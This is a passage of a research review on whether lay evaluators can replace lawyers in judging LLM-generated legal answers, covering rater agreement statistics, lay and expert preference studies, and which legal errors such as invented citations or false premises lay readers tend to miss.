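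The same problem affects detection rates. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and that the lawyer who provides the reference standard catches 80 of them but also marks 45 correct answers as wrong. A perfect evaluator would object to only 80 of the 125 answers the lawyer marked as wrong, for an apparent detection rate of 64%. The shortfall would be due entirely to the lawyer's errors.

Agreement between lay evaluators and lawyers means little unless the study also reports how closely lawyers agree with one another on the same answers. A correlation of 0.55 between a lay evaluator and a lawyer would be close to the professors' 0.58, but far below the 0.93 that Nagl lists for attorneys scoring easier Korean bar exam questions.

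A fair comparison also has to use figures of the same kind, namely a lay evaluator's agreement with one lawyer and two lawyers' agreement with each other. In the US legal research study, LLM judges reached kappas of 0.71 to 0.73 with the majority view of three attorneys, while the attorneys reached 0.64 with each other. The higher kappas don't show that the judges did better than the attorneys, because a majority view is a steadier target than one person's.

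Fan and colleagues used a fairer test. They left out one expert at a time and checked whether that expert's score or their LLM judge's score was closer to the average of the other two experts' scores. The judge's score was closer on 34 to 37 of the 50 answers, depending on which expert was left out, and they concluded that the judge could replace a human annotator. This shows that the judge's scores were steadier than a single expert's, but not that they reflected more legal knowledge, because a rater who avoids extreme scores can often come closer to an average than an expert with a strong and correct opinion.

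### Does disagreement among lawyers justify lay scoring?

Lawyers and lay evaluators may be wrong in different ways. This is a problem for the argument that, if lawyers can't agree on a score, there is no right score for lay evaluators to miss and researchers may as well use the cheaper option.

Say an answer deserves 4 out of 10 because it relies on an overruled case. Lawyers notice the problem but differ on how much it matters, so their scores scatter around 4. Lay evaluators don't notice it, and their scores cluster around 8. If a group shares an error of $b$ points and its members' scores scatter with a standard deviation of $s$, the typical error of the average of $n$ people is

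$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}}$$

Only the second term shrinks as the group grows. With invented but plausible numbers, the typical errors are:

| | 1 person | 4 people | 16 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lawyers** (no shared error, scatter of 2) | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| **Lay evaluators who miss the overruled case** (shared error of 4, scatter of 1) | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| **Lay evaluators on an easier question** (shared error of 1, scatter of 2) | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

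The lay evaluators who miss the overruled case agree with each other more than the lawyers do, but they are further from the right score, however many of them take part. On the easier question, four lay evaluators come closer to the right score than one lawyer. So the objection is partly valid against studies that rely on a single lawyer, provided that the error lay people share is small.

The 1968 grades allow a rough guess at how closely a large group of laymen would match the professors. If laymen agreed with each other about as well as the professors did, a very large group of them would reach a correlation of about 0.74 with the professors' average, the same as a single professor. If they agreed less well, the group's correlation could rise higher. Two laymen are far too few to show how well laymen agree.

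Disagreement among experts tends to average out in a large panel when it comes from random error or the preferences of individuals. Outside law, *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961) found that these two sources accounted for more than half of the variation in grades for student writing. But lawyers can also share errors, for instance if everyone on the panel learned a rule before it changed, and a reliability of 0.96 would not rule this out.

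Averaging is also the wrong remedy when the law is unsettled. If two lawyers give an answer 8 because they accept its reading of a statute, and two give it 3 because they reject that reading, none of them would defend the average of 5.5. A majority vote has a similar problem. In the Thai study, when the grading rules didn't cover a point, most of the LLM judges (22 out of 26) gave scores that matched or came close to the majority's interpretation. None arrived at the minority's, although it was defensible. A better approach for such answers is to record both scores as acceptable and count a lay evaluator as wrong only for giving a score that no lawyer would defend.

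## What do lay readers prefer in a legal answer?

Lay evaluators who don't know the law have to judge an answer by other qualities, such as how clear or thorough it seems. In the most direct experiments, lay people slightly preferred legal advice from a language model to advice from lawyers. Law professors have shown a similar preference, so lay people weren't necessarily fooled by fluent text.

### Three experiments with British readers

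*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments with 288 UK residents recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The researchers prepared 18 requests for advice, six each on traffic, planning and property law, inspired by questions on an online legal forum. ChatGPT-4o answered every request, and so did a lawyer who specialized in that area of law. The three lawyers worked unpaid and, as the researchers had asked, kept their answers short.

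In the first experiment, 100 people each read 18 answers, nine from each source. They rated from 1 to 9 how far they agreed that they "would feel confident acting on the advice provided". Half saw a label above each answer naming its source. The second experiment repeated the unlabeled version with 78 new people.

| | ChatGPT's advice | Lawyers' advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Source hidden (50 people)** | 7.23 | 6.74 | 0.49 |
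| **Source hidden, repeated (78 people)** | 7.08 | 6.82 | 0.26 |
| **Source shown (50 people)** | 7.42 | 7.30 | 0.12 |

The difference was modest, and it was statistically significant only in the two groups without labels. If the differences between people follow a bell curve, the reported effect sizes imply that about 71% of the first unlabelled group and 64% of the second gave ChatGPT's advice the higher average rating. On the whole, people were fairly willing to act on either kind of advice.

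The labels mainly seem to have helped the lawyers, whose average was 0.56 points higher in the labelled group. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have felt they ought to trust a lawyer. The evidence that labels change the preference is weak, because the data are only about 1.6 times as likely if they do as if they don't. A label effect would fit with what people say when asked about sources by name, however. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) found in a survey on several topics that the public generally trusts LLMs less than experts. Researchers who want lay people to judge the text and not its author should therefore hide the source.

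Hiding the source of an answer may not work completely. In the third experiment, 110 people rated the same answers on a scale from "definitely LLM generated" to "definitely lawyer generated". Given one answer of each kind, a participant had a 59% chance of rating the lawyer's answer as more likely to be a lawyer's, compared with 50% for guessing. This is not the share of answers whose source participants identified correctly. These participants were not the ones who rated the advice, so the result can't show whether people who recognized ChatGPT's style also preferred it.

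Schneiders and colleagues state that they did not evaluate the accuracy of the advice, because they were interested in what people would act on. Their experiments therefore can't show that readers preferred worse advice, although the lawyer and ChatGPT did not name the same statute for one traffic question.

### Shorter, denser and more popular

ChatGPT's answers were shorter than the lawyers', averaging 124 words against 170, but harder to read. They averaged 72 on Lix, a measure that adds the average sentence length to the percentage of long words, while the lawyers' answers averaged 57. A score above 60 counts as very difficult. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have mistaken complexity for quality, but they did not test this.

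One of their examples suggests another explanation. A tenant faces eviction under a "no pets" clause for keeping a dog that the landlord had verbally allowed. ChatGPT answers that the earlier consent could have changed the contract if the tenant can prove it. It names two statutes and suggests contacting Shelter, a housing charity, if negotiations fail. The lawyer explains why it is hard to show that a conversation changed a lease, and cites a Supreme Court ruling on clauses that require changes to be in writing. The lawyer mentions two legal options but describes only one, and doesn't tell the tenant what to do next.

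A tenant could reasonably find ChatGPT's answer more useful, even if its long words didn't impress them. But only the lawyer warns the tenant about a clause requiring changes to be in writing, which might decide the case. A lay reader who saw only ChatGPT's answer would have no reason to notice that this warning was missing.

Some people with real legal problems ask for plain language. *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* (JUSTICE, 2026) draws on chatbot conversations that the British law reform charity and the Administrative Fairness Lab collected from 77 people. Several asked for simple terms, and one pasted in an email from their own lawyer and asked for it in "normal person language". These requests don't necessarily contradict the Lix scores, because Lix measures the length of words and sentences, not how well the text is organized.

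Evidence from medicine suggests that readability formulas don't fully capture how well lay readers feel they understand an answer. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) found no significant difference in length or readability score between answers from doctors and from an LLM, but lay participants said they understood the LLM's answers better.

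The comparison may also have been unfair to the lawyers. They rarely write one-paragraph advice, and with only one lawyer per field, participants may have been reacting to three people's writing styles. Mixing the answers could also have sharpened the contrast. *Are Experts Needed in Human Evaluation?* (Reiter, 2023) describes a study of short replies for counselling sessions. Raters gave the same therapist-written replies lower scores when they also saw replies from GPT-3 than when they saw replies from GPT-2, an older and weaker model. The effect was much stronger among lay people than among therapists.

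### Lay users agree with the LLM judge

Developers often train language models on lay people's preferences, so a model later used as a judge may have picked up those preferences. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in dietetics and mental health in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*. In each field, ten experts (registered dietitians or clinical psychologists) and ten lay users compared answers from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo to 25 instructions, choosing the better answer overall for each instruction. GPT-4 was the LLM judge.

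| Agreement between | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts and other experts** | 75% | 72% |
| **Experts and the LLM judge** | 64% | 60% |
| **Lay users and the LLM judge** | 80% | 80% |

Experts agreed with each other 73% of the time across both fields. Telling the judge to act as an expert raised its agreement with the experts by four percentage points and lowered its agreement with the lay users by the same amount. Both changes fit the idea that the judge's default preferences are closer to lay people's.

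Szymanski and colleagues don't report how often the lay users agreed with the experts, and these figures aren't enough to calculate it. In dietetics, they could have agreed anywhere from 44% of the time, if the two groups never disagreed with the judge on the same choice, to 84%, if the experts rejected the judge's choice every time the lay users did. The experts agreed with each other less than 84% of the time.

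The gap between the two groups may also be less certain than it looks. All the percentages for the judge are multiples of four, which suggests they are counts out of 25 instructions. If so, the lay users agreed with the judge on 20 instructions and the experts on 15 or 16. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, although the paper reports it as highly significant.

In their explanations, the experts objected to inaccurate or harmful advice and often preferred a short answer that would not overwhelm a client. The judge missed some harmful advice and tended to treat more detail as greater clarity. Lay users may do the same, but Szymanski and colleagues analysed only the experts' and the judge's explanations.

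*The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) compared models' judgements about consent to contracts with those from an earlier survey of lay people and legal professionals. Most models' judgements were closer to those of the lay people. The models and survey respondents gave opinions about a dispute, though, and did not score generated answers.

In the counselling study, lay people's and experts' scores for whether a reply was acceptable had a correlation of 0.74 when GPT-2 wrote the replies, but only 0.44 when GPT-3 did. Reiter thinks GPT-3's faults may have been more subtle, or its fluency may have misled lay people. Another possibility is that the GPT-3 replies were more alike in quality, since correlations tend to fall when there is less variation to detect, even if the raters are just as good. Either way, the correlation of 0.63 that two laymen achieved on law school essays in 1968 may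 be too optimistic for answers from current models, which are far more fluent than GPT-3.

### Law professors chose the LLM's answers too

Legal experts can prefer an LLM's answers too, so a lay reader's preference for them is not necessarily a sign of ignorance. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), 16 American contracts professors answered questions that students might ask after class. Each professor answered about ten of the 40 questions, ideally within three minutes and without research. Two Google systems answered the same questions: Gemini 2.5 Pro, and NotebookLM, which could consult the course textbook. The professors then compared 2,918 pairs of answers without knowing who had written them, and chose from each pair the answer they would rather give to a student.

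When the 16 professors compared a colleague's answer with an LLM's, they chose the LLM's about 75% of the time, and all 16 preferred the LLMs overall. They flagged the LLMs' answers as harmful to student learning at a rate of 3.5%, compared with 12.1% for their colleagues' answers. The rates for individual professors ranged from 1% to almost 40%.

The professors who judged these answers knew contract law and were instructed to consider doctrinal accuracy as well as clarity and usefulness for teaching. So lay people who prefer an LLM's answer may be choosing the better one. But the professors were choosing explanations for students, not advice for clients, and the answers they compared with the LLM's had taken a few minutes to write. The result doesn't show that an LLM would give a better answer than a lawyer who had researched the question.

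The professors' choices were also associated with style. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival, on a logarithmic scale, had about 1.9 times the odds of being chosen when the other measured features were equal. Nagl also notes that pairwise judges have a length bias, which might have affected the lawyers studied by Yang and colleagues.

The professors also chose answers with worse readability scores more often, so it is harder to treat a liking for dense text as a weakness of lay readers. But they may have liked the LLMs' answers for their content, which happened to come in longer words and sentences. Salinas and colleagues found that the LLMs won more often than the measured features of style could explain, so better content plausibly explains part of their lead.

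### The same preference for different reasons

Two groups can prefer the same system without agreeing about which of its answers are good. Suppose lay people and professors both choose the LLM's answer in 75% of pairs, but for unrelated reasons. They would make the same choice in

$$0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.625$$

or 62.5% of pairs by chance alone, so kappa would be zero. A study that reported only the two 75% figures would make lay people look like a good substitute for professors, even though their choices on individual pairs carried no information about what the professors would choose.

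When choosing between an answer from Gemini and one from a colleague, two professors agreed about 77% of the time on policy questions, but only about 65% of the time on hypothetical cases and questions about doctrine. If each had picked Gemini at random in 76% of pairs, they would have agreed about 63% of the time. Salinas and colleagues see evidence of a shared professional standard because agreement was well above the lowest level that the win rates allow. Compared with the 63% expected by chance, though, the evidence is strong for policy questions but weak for hypothetical cases and doctrine.

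A better test is whether people like an LLM's answers less when they are wrong or dangerous. No such test exists for the legal advice in the British experiments, but Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues (2024) ran one in medicine, in *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*. In their study, 64 patients and 15 physicians rated ChatGPT's and forum physicians' answers to 100 questions from a German health forum. Both groups preferred ChatGPT's answers. The patients rated them 4.04 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 2.98 for the forum's answers, and the physicians also rated them more correct.

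At least one physician flagged 16 of the ChatGPT answers as potentially harmful. Physicians rated these answers as less useful than the others (3.93 against 4.59), while patients' ratings showed no difference. Spotting the danger sometimes required specialist knowledge, such as knowing that gallstones larger than 3 cm carry a higher risk of cancer. The contrast between the groups is somewhat exaggerated because the physicians who flagged the answers also contributed to the lower ratings. For 15 of the 16 answers, only one of the three physicians in the field saw a danger.

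Shekar and colleagues found a similar but less clear-cut pattern. Lay participants rated an LLM's accurate medical answers above doctors' answers, and its less accurate answers about the same as doctors'. They also said they were inclined to follow the less accurate advice. They may have noticed some difference in quality, but not enough to deter them. Physicians had checked the accuracy of only the LLM's answers, so we can't tell from this study whether participants were wrong to rate the less accurate ones as highly as the doctors'.

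Lay people can also have a preference that experts don't share. Earlier expert reviews found answers from ChatGPT and official institutions about equally good on the risks of medical imaging. Yet in *Patients prefer ChatGPT to institutional websites for questions on radiation-based imaging exams* (2026), 328 patients who didn't know the sources rated ChatGPT higher by 0.70 points out of 7 for satisfaction and 0.65 for trust. They rated it only 0.27 points higher for comprehensibility, so ease of reading may not be the main reason for the preference.

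Lay people don't always prefer the chatbot, either. *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages* (2025) compared chatbot and physician replies to cancer patients. On questions about medical decisions, a panel of patients gave the chatbot's replies one of the two lowest trust ratings 49% of the time, compared with 7% for physicians' replies. On questions that only called for patient education, trust did not differ significantly.

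### What lay preference measures well

Lay readers are better judges than lawyers of whether the public can understand a legal answer, because lawyers may overestimate what a client understands. But a clarity rating measures only whether readers feel they have understood, so a short comprehension test is stronger evidence. For example, tenants could read the lawyer's answer about the dog and then say what they need to look for in their lease. A tenant who rates the answer as clear but doesn't mention a clause on written changes has missed its main point.

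Preferences can also measure how much lay readers trust an answer, as long as researchers don't treat that trust as evidence that the answer is reliable. In the UK survey, regular LLM users trusted information from LLMs more than other respondents did, so a panel of frequent users may give higher scores than the public would.

Lay readers' preferences may also depend on their education. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026) presented people in urban India with two chatbots, one designed to be accurate and the other to be acceptable to patients. The acceptable one was preferred by 54%, but more educated participants tended to choose the accurate one. Some participants felt that a consultation without a prescription had little value. Legal clients might likewise prefer an answer that gives them something to do over one that correctly tells them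 they have no case.

Willingness to act is the closest measure of likely use, but it is a statement about an imaginary situation. Participants in the British experiments judged advice for someone else's problem and had nothing to lose. In the survey behind JUSTICE's chatbot conversations, 233 people had used a chatbot for help with a recent legal dispute, and only 6% of them relied on it alone. The chatbot users consulted 3.7 sources on average, but were less likely than other people with disputes to have asked a solicitor. The survey did not establish whether they acted on the chatbot's advice.

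People who consult several sources may still miss a mistake. *Law at Your Fingertips* (2026), an interview study of people who looked for legal information on Chinese video platforms, found that lay people often lacked the awareness, willingness and methods to verify that information. Even those who compared several versions sometimes couldn't decide which to follow.

Likely use becomes most informative in combination with lawyers' scores for correctness. Suppose lawyers find errors in a sample of answers from two systems, and lay readers then say whether they would act on those wrong answers:

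| | Answers that are wrong | Wrong answers that readers would act on | All answers that are wrong and that readers would act on |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System X** | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| **System Y** | 15% | 40% | 6% |

In this invented example, System X makes fewer mistakes but may mislead more people, perhaps because System Y expresses doubt where it is likely to be wrong. Lawyers alone would rate System X as safer, and lay readers alone might also prefer it because its answers sound more certain. Detecting the problem takes both groups, but the lawyers only need to find the wrong answers.

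## Which legal errors do lay evaluators miss?

Anyone who reads a legal answer carefully can spot some of its errors. Lay evaluators could find others if they had the right materials and took the time to use them. The remaining errors are noticeable only to a reader who already knows the rule. Most of the evidence on how hard each kind is to find comes from law, but the studies that planted errors tested language models rather than people.

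### The traffic ticket

Checking an answer can take many steps, as with one of the 18 requests in the British experiments. The writer's father has received a ticket for breaking "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". The father got stuck after a speed bump and blocked the road, then ran away when an angry driver banged on his windscreen.

Schneiders and colleagues print both replies. ChatGPT's reply repeats the name of the law and states that the section prohibits causing unnecessary obstruction with a vehicle. It suggests as a defence that the father was escaping danger and did not block the road wilfully. The lawyer assumes that the ticket refers to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which prohibits breaking a traffic order for a particular road, such as a ban on waiting. The lawyer treats the father's story as grounds for a lower penalty, not as a defence.

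A lay evaluator who sees only ChatGPT's reply has little reason to doubt it, because it matches the question. Two small clues that the Act's name is wrong are the American spelling of "Offenses" and the lack of a year, which the title of a British Act normally includes. An evaluator who noticed them could search for the title on the government's free legislation website in a few minutes. Finding nothing would suggest that the name is wrong, but wouldn't show which Act the ticket referred to. Besides the lawyer's guess, another candidate is section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Act 1988. Its number matches the ticket, but the offence it covers, driving over the alcohol limit, doesn't fit the story. The question doesn't contain enough information to identify the right Act, though the ticket itself probably does. It would therefore be unsafe to use the lawyer's reply as the reference standard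 just because a lawyer wrote it.

Lay evaluators can still judge how each reply handles uncertainty. The lawyer writes "I presume" and points out that the father "rode" over the bump but seems to have been in a car. ChatGPT's reply includes no warning that the name of the law might be wrong.

Participants in the experiments saw only one reply to each request, so they couldn't notice that the two replies conflicted. The median participant finished the first experiment in just under 15 minutes, or less than 50 seconds per request. Nobody had asked them to check anything, and ratings made that quickly don't show what they could have found if they had tried.

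### What it takes to see each kind of error

The table orders errors roughly by what an evaluator needs to spot them. An *authority* is a statute, court decision or other legal source that an answer cites in support. The times are guesses and assume a short answer.

| Error | What a lay evaluator needs | Rough time | Would a careful lay evaluator find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer contradicts itself | The answer | A few minutes | Usually |
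| It conflicts with a supplied text | That text | Minutes for a page, hours for a long contract | Usually, if the wording is plain |
| It cites an invented authority | A database with good coverage | 2 to 5 minutes per citation | Usually |
| It cites a real authority that doesn't say what the answer claims | The full text of the authority | 10 minutes to an hour per citation | Often |
| It applies law from the wrong place | The user's location and a note on which law applies there | A few minutes | Often |
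| It applies outdated law | A service that tracks later changes | 5 to 15 minutes per citation | Seldom without such a service |
| It omits an exception, deadline or condition | A full statement of the rule | No clear limit | Seldom |
| It accepts a false premise in the question | A reason to doubt the question, then the relevant law | No clear limit | Seldom |

### Errors that show in the text

Internal contradictions appear even in very formal legal writing. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three language models take the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. In the written part, where candidates draft a judgment, one model dated its judgment before the appeal it was deciding, an error anyone could notice.

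The paper also contradicts itself. It criticizes one model for naming a single-member panel, on the grounds that the case needed three members, and another for naming several members, on the grounds that the same case needed one. A lay reader can see that one of these criticisms must be wrong, but would need to know Polish procedure to tell which.

Conflicts with a supplied text are similar, except that the evaluator has more to read. Han, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEGALSCOPE*, gave 28 models prompts based on real Chinese judgments. The models had to argue for or against the court's view of an issue, using only the facts in the prompt. The answers were usually fluent and cited plausible rules, but five failures kept recurring:

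- The cited law was irrelevant, outdated or too broad for the point.
- The answer left out a condition of the rule, such as fault, causation or who has to prove what.
- It added facts or evidence that were not in the prompt.
- It argued for the wrong side, or changed sides midway.
- It jumped from an abstract rule to a conclusion without applying the rule to the facts.

A lay evaluator who can see the prompt could find added facts and switches from one side to the other, and perhaps some of the jumps in reasoning. For example, in one case, answers defending a court's refusal to order a new expert appraisal included invented details about the original appraisal. Irrelevant law and missing conditions are much harder to find without legal knowledge. Han and colleagues don't report how common each failure was, so we can't tell what share of the errors lay evaluators might catch.

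Checking an answer against the supplied facts may also be harder than it sounds. Two practising lawyers scored 280 of the answers. Their agreement (weighted kappa) was 0.68 on whether the cited law was relevant, but 0.56 on whether the answer kept to the facts, the assigned side and the other instructions.

A lay evaluator who notices a mismatch may not know how serious it is. In another of the British examples, a neighbour seems about to knock down a house without permission. ChatGPT cites a section that it says concerns conservation areas, but the question doesn't mention one. A careful lay reader could spot this, but couldn't say whether the section is relevant to a house outside a conservation area.

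### Looking up an authority

Invented authorities are fairly easy to find with a good database. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) built a test from 1,300 short legal passages, most of them from American appeal briefs filed before 2022, and planted errors in half of the brief excerpts. They then asked language models with search tools to find the errors. All but the smallest model found more than 80% of the citations to non-existent cases and of those that paired one case's name with another's reference. In one real mismatch, a model had cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas" with the reference for *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* A lay evaluator who looked up the reference would see at once that it belongs to a different case.

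The bigger risk is that lay evaluators will mark genuine citations as invented. The test included 132 genuine citations that returned no result in CourtListener, a free database of American court opinions. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked 66% of them as invented, and GPT-5, a model from August 2025, marked 25%. Lay evaluators who treat "no results" as proof would make the same mistake. The problem may be growing, because Liu and colleagues found that newer models tend to cite less famous cases, which free databases are more likely to lack. Commercial databases have better coverage but can charge up to $100 per search. In Canada, a free database has nearly all court decisions since 2001, so lay evaluators could check Canadian citations more cheaply.

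If the cited authority exists, the evaluator still has to read it to check that it supports the claim. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, tested whether seven language models, given the full text of a decision by New York's highest court, could tell if it supported a short claim about it. The models wrongly accepted 4.3% of the claims that the decision contradicted and 15.4% of the claims that it didn't address. People may well have the same difficulty, since they can point to a sentence that contradicts a claim but have to read the whole decision to confirm that it doesn't address one.

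Some of these checks may be easier for people than for models. The models did worst on claims that a decision relied on an earlier case that it never mentions. A lay evaluator could test such a claim in seconds by searching the decision for the case's name. Claims that attribute the majority's view to a dissenting judge, or the reverse, would be harder to check. Lay evaluators who find the right sentence may not realize that it comes from the dissent.

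Legal knowledge can even get in the way of this kind of check. One decision mentions a traffic offence only by its section number. Most of the models accepted a claim that described the offence as leaving the scene of a personal injury accident. The description is accurate, but Demir and Canbaz count the claim as unsupported because the decision doesn't contain it. A lay evaluator who had never heard of the section would probably also mark the claim unsupported, while a lawyer might reasonably call it true. Researchers therefore need to tell evaluators whether to judge if a claim is true or if the cited source supports it.

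The best available figures on how long evaluation takes come from science. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, experts took 45 to 50 minutes to rank three long reports by preference. They took about 90 minutes when they also had to flag irrelevant passages, judge coverage and check the citations for five to eight claims in each report. The extra time works out at no more than about three minutes per claim, but the experts had the relevant excerpts in front of them. A lay evaluator who had to find the right passage in a long judgment would take considerably longer.

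People who are given the excerpts can be stricter than a model. In a follow-up, 15 AI researchers checked 80 claims and disagreed with the LLM judge on 31% of them. In 85% of those disagreements, the judge had accepted a claim that the researchers considered not fully supported.

Lay evaluators can read a decision, such as *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, without learning that a later decision overruled it. CourtListener doesn't show whether a decision is still good law, so they would need a paid service or a lawyer to find out. Law from the wrong jurisdiction is easier to spot, since the name of a court or statute often shows where it comes from. For example, an evaluator who knows that the user lives in Ontario can question an answer that relies on a New York statute.

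### What the answer omits or takes for granted

When an answer omits an exception to a rule, there is nothing on the page to look up, so the evaluator has to know that the exception exists or suspect it and search for it. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) describes an experiment that suggests why this is hard. Lay people and lawyers used the same facts to write claims for a mock online court, and the lay people were less effective at reporting legally important details. Retired judges, who didn't know who had written each claim, also rated the lay claims lower overall, though with exceptions in both directions. Writing a claim is different from scoring an answer, but someone who doesn't realize that a date matters is unlikely to notice that an answer leaves out a deadline.

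A false premise is even harder to spot because the error is in the question. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, give the example of a question about how the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, requires companies to submit their assessments and safeguards to a public registry. The law has no such requirement, but many systems answered as if it did.

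They also tested six systems on GDPR questions written by a legal expert, 26 of which contained a false premise. All six systems made unsupported claims in a larger share of their answers to the false-premise questions than to general research questions. For one system based on GPT-5, the share was 31% for false-premise questions and 16% for general ones. The pattern was less consistent for questions about Luxembourg's civil code. The measure counts any unsupported claim, so it doesn't show how many answers accepted the false premise.

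The text of the GDPR is free online, so a lay evaluator could in principle check the registry question. But they would first have to suspect that the duty it assumes doesn't exist, and then confirm that none of the law's 99 articles contains it.

Lay evaluators may also penalize an answer that correctly challenges the user. In another of the British examples, a council has refused permission for a metal fence and objected to its colour. ChatGPT advises the user to comply. The lawyer writes that a fence within certain height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its colour or material, unless special rules apply, for example in a conservation area. An evaluator who assumes the council is right might mark the lawyer down for contradicting it.

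Lou and Shin argue that people without lawyers are especially likely to start from mistaken legal ideas and to trust an answer that confirms them. They don't measure how often this happens, but if it is common, many lay evaluators may share the user's mistaken idea.

### Not knowing and not checking

Evaluators can miss an error because they lack the knowledge to recognize it or because they didn't check. Fabricated citations in court filings show that legal training doesn't prevent the second problem. Liu and colleagues identified more than 1,000 filings with such citations, and the number is growing every year. Lawyers know how to look up a case, but some who filed fabricated citations told the court that they had been short of time. Courts have found that people who represent themselves often don't know that AI can invent cases, and many can't afford the databases needed to check. A reminder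 to check would therefore help lawyers more than people who represent themselves.

We can't tell from the 1,000 filings how often lawyers miss invented citations, because the total includes filings by people without lawyers and there is no record of the invented citations that lawyers caught before filing. But lawyers made citation errors before language models existed. While testing their system on the older briefs, Liu and colleagues came across more than ten genuine mistakes that the original authors had missed.

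The Polish exam shows what experts can find when they do look closely. The exam's own jury graded the three judgments, and GPT-4o graded them separately with the official criteria and the correct legal analysis to hand:

| Model | Use of legal provisions, jury (out of 30) | Use of legal provisions, GPT-4o (out of 30) | Total, jury (out of 100) | Total, GPT-4o (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 28 | 37 | 88 |
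| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 | 28 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 0 | 28 | 8 | 85 |

Karp and colleagues report that the judgments looked legally valid at first, even to the jury. On closer reading, the jury found provisions that did not exist, real provisions applied to the wrong point, and incoherent reasoning. Every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions, and none came near the pass mark of 50. For language, the jury gave the two stronger models 7 out of 10 and GPT-4o gave them 8, so their large disagreement was about the law.

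No lay evaluators took part in the study, which covers only one case and three models from 2025. But if members of the jury were misled at first, a lay evaluator who reads quickly probably would be too. A second reading would help a lay evaluator less than it would help the jury, because a lay evaluator could look up whether a provision exists but would struggle to see that a real one had been misapplied.

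Partial expertise may create a separate problem. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, near-experts deferred to the LLM judge more often than deep experts did in 151 cases where the experts and the judge disagreed about whether a passage was relevant. After seeing the judge's reasoning where it was available, the experts could keep their own answer, switch to the judge's, or call the difference subjective. Near-experts and deep experts kept their own answers about equally often, in 15% to 17% of cases. Otherwise, deep experts generally called the difference subjective instead of switching.

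Switching isn't necessarily a mistake, since the judge may have been right. The study also had only five annotators and concerned relevance, not factual errors. Still, it suggests that people who know less about the exact question are easier to persuade. If the same is true in law, researchers should collect lay evaluators' scores before showing them any explanation from a model.

### The missing experiment

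A direct test would be to give lay people and lawyers the same legal answers with known errors planted in them. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Demir and Canbaz did this, so their results don't show how many of the errors lay evaluators would miss, or how many more they would miss than lawyers.

Researchers could adapt the materials from both studies for such a test. Half of each group would see only the answers, and the other half would also get the sources and enough time to read them. If the sources helped lay evaluators catch errors as often as the lawyers, the original gap would have arisen mainly because lay evaluators lacked the sources or didn't check them. If a gap remained, legal knowledge would be the more likely explanation, especially if records of the pages people opened showed that lay evaluators had read the relevant passage and still missed the error. To measure false alarms,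 the set would also need many correct answers, including some with genuine citations that are hard to find. Both studies planted errors only in citations and in claims about cases, so a lawyer would have to write new items with missing exceptions and false premises.

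## Which legal judgements can non-lawyers make as well as lawyers?

Crowd workers can match law students at understanding what a short passage of a legal document says, at least when researchers exclude passages the workers disagree on. Most of the evidence is about labelling privacy policies rather than scoring generated answers, and it mostly compares lay people with law students rather than qualified lawyers.

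### Ten crowd workers and ten law students

In *Calpric*, Qiu, Lie and Austin (2023) had ten crowd workers and ten law students label 600 passages from website privacy policies. The labellers decided whether each passage was about a certain kind of data, such as health or location data, and whether the company collects, shares or stores that data. Besides yes and no, they could answer that the user has a choice, that the passage is ambiguous, or that it doesn't mention the practice. The researchers accepted a label only if at least eight of the ten people in a group chose it.

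| | Law students | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| **Average agreement within the group** | 91% | 88% |
| **Labels accepted** | 83% | 81% |
| **Accepted labels that were correct** | 99% | 98% |
| **Cost per accepted label** | $8.20 | $0.92 |

Software had already cut the policies into short passages about one kind of data, so nobody had to read a whole policy or search for the relevant sentence. In a smaller test on three policies, individual crowd workers' labels were right 78% of the time for such passages, 63% for paragraphs and 55% when the workers had the whole policy. (The percentages fit counts out of 60, so they are rough.) For example, some workers with a full policy selected only the first half of the sentence "We do not track your location unless we have your opt-in consent" and labelled it as a plain no.

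The 98% and 99% figures measure agreement with older labels by other law students, and no lawyer labelled the passages for comparison. Only about 4% of labels in the collection that supplied the passages record that a company denies engaging in a practice, so the test gave people few chances to overlook a "not".

The ninefold difference in cost appears to compare ten law students with ten crowd workers. The $8.20 appears to pay for all ten students, so one student's reading of a passage would cost about 68 cents, while ten crowd workers together cost about 75 cents. Researchers who would be satisfied with one law student per passage would therefore save nothing by hiring ten crowd workers. Availability may be a better reason to use crowd workers, since an offer of $20 an hour attracted only three law students in four weeks and the researchers had to raise it to $31.

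### What "accepted" leaves out

Requiring eight votes out of ten can produce very accurate labels from mediocre individual ones. Suppose each worker has an 80% chance of labelling a passage correctly and the workers' errors are independent. At least eight will then agree on the correct label for about 68% of passages, and on the same wrong label for fewer than one in 10,000. The real error rate of 2% is low but far higher than this calculation predicts, so most readers probably misread some passages in the same way. Some of the older labels may also be wrong.

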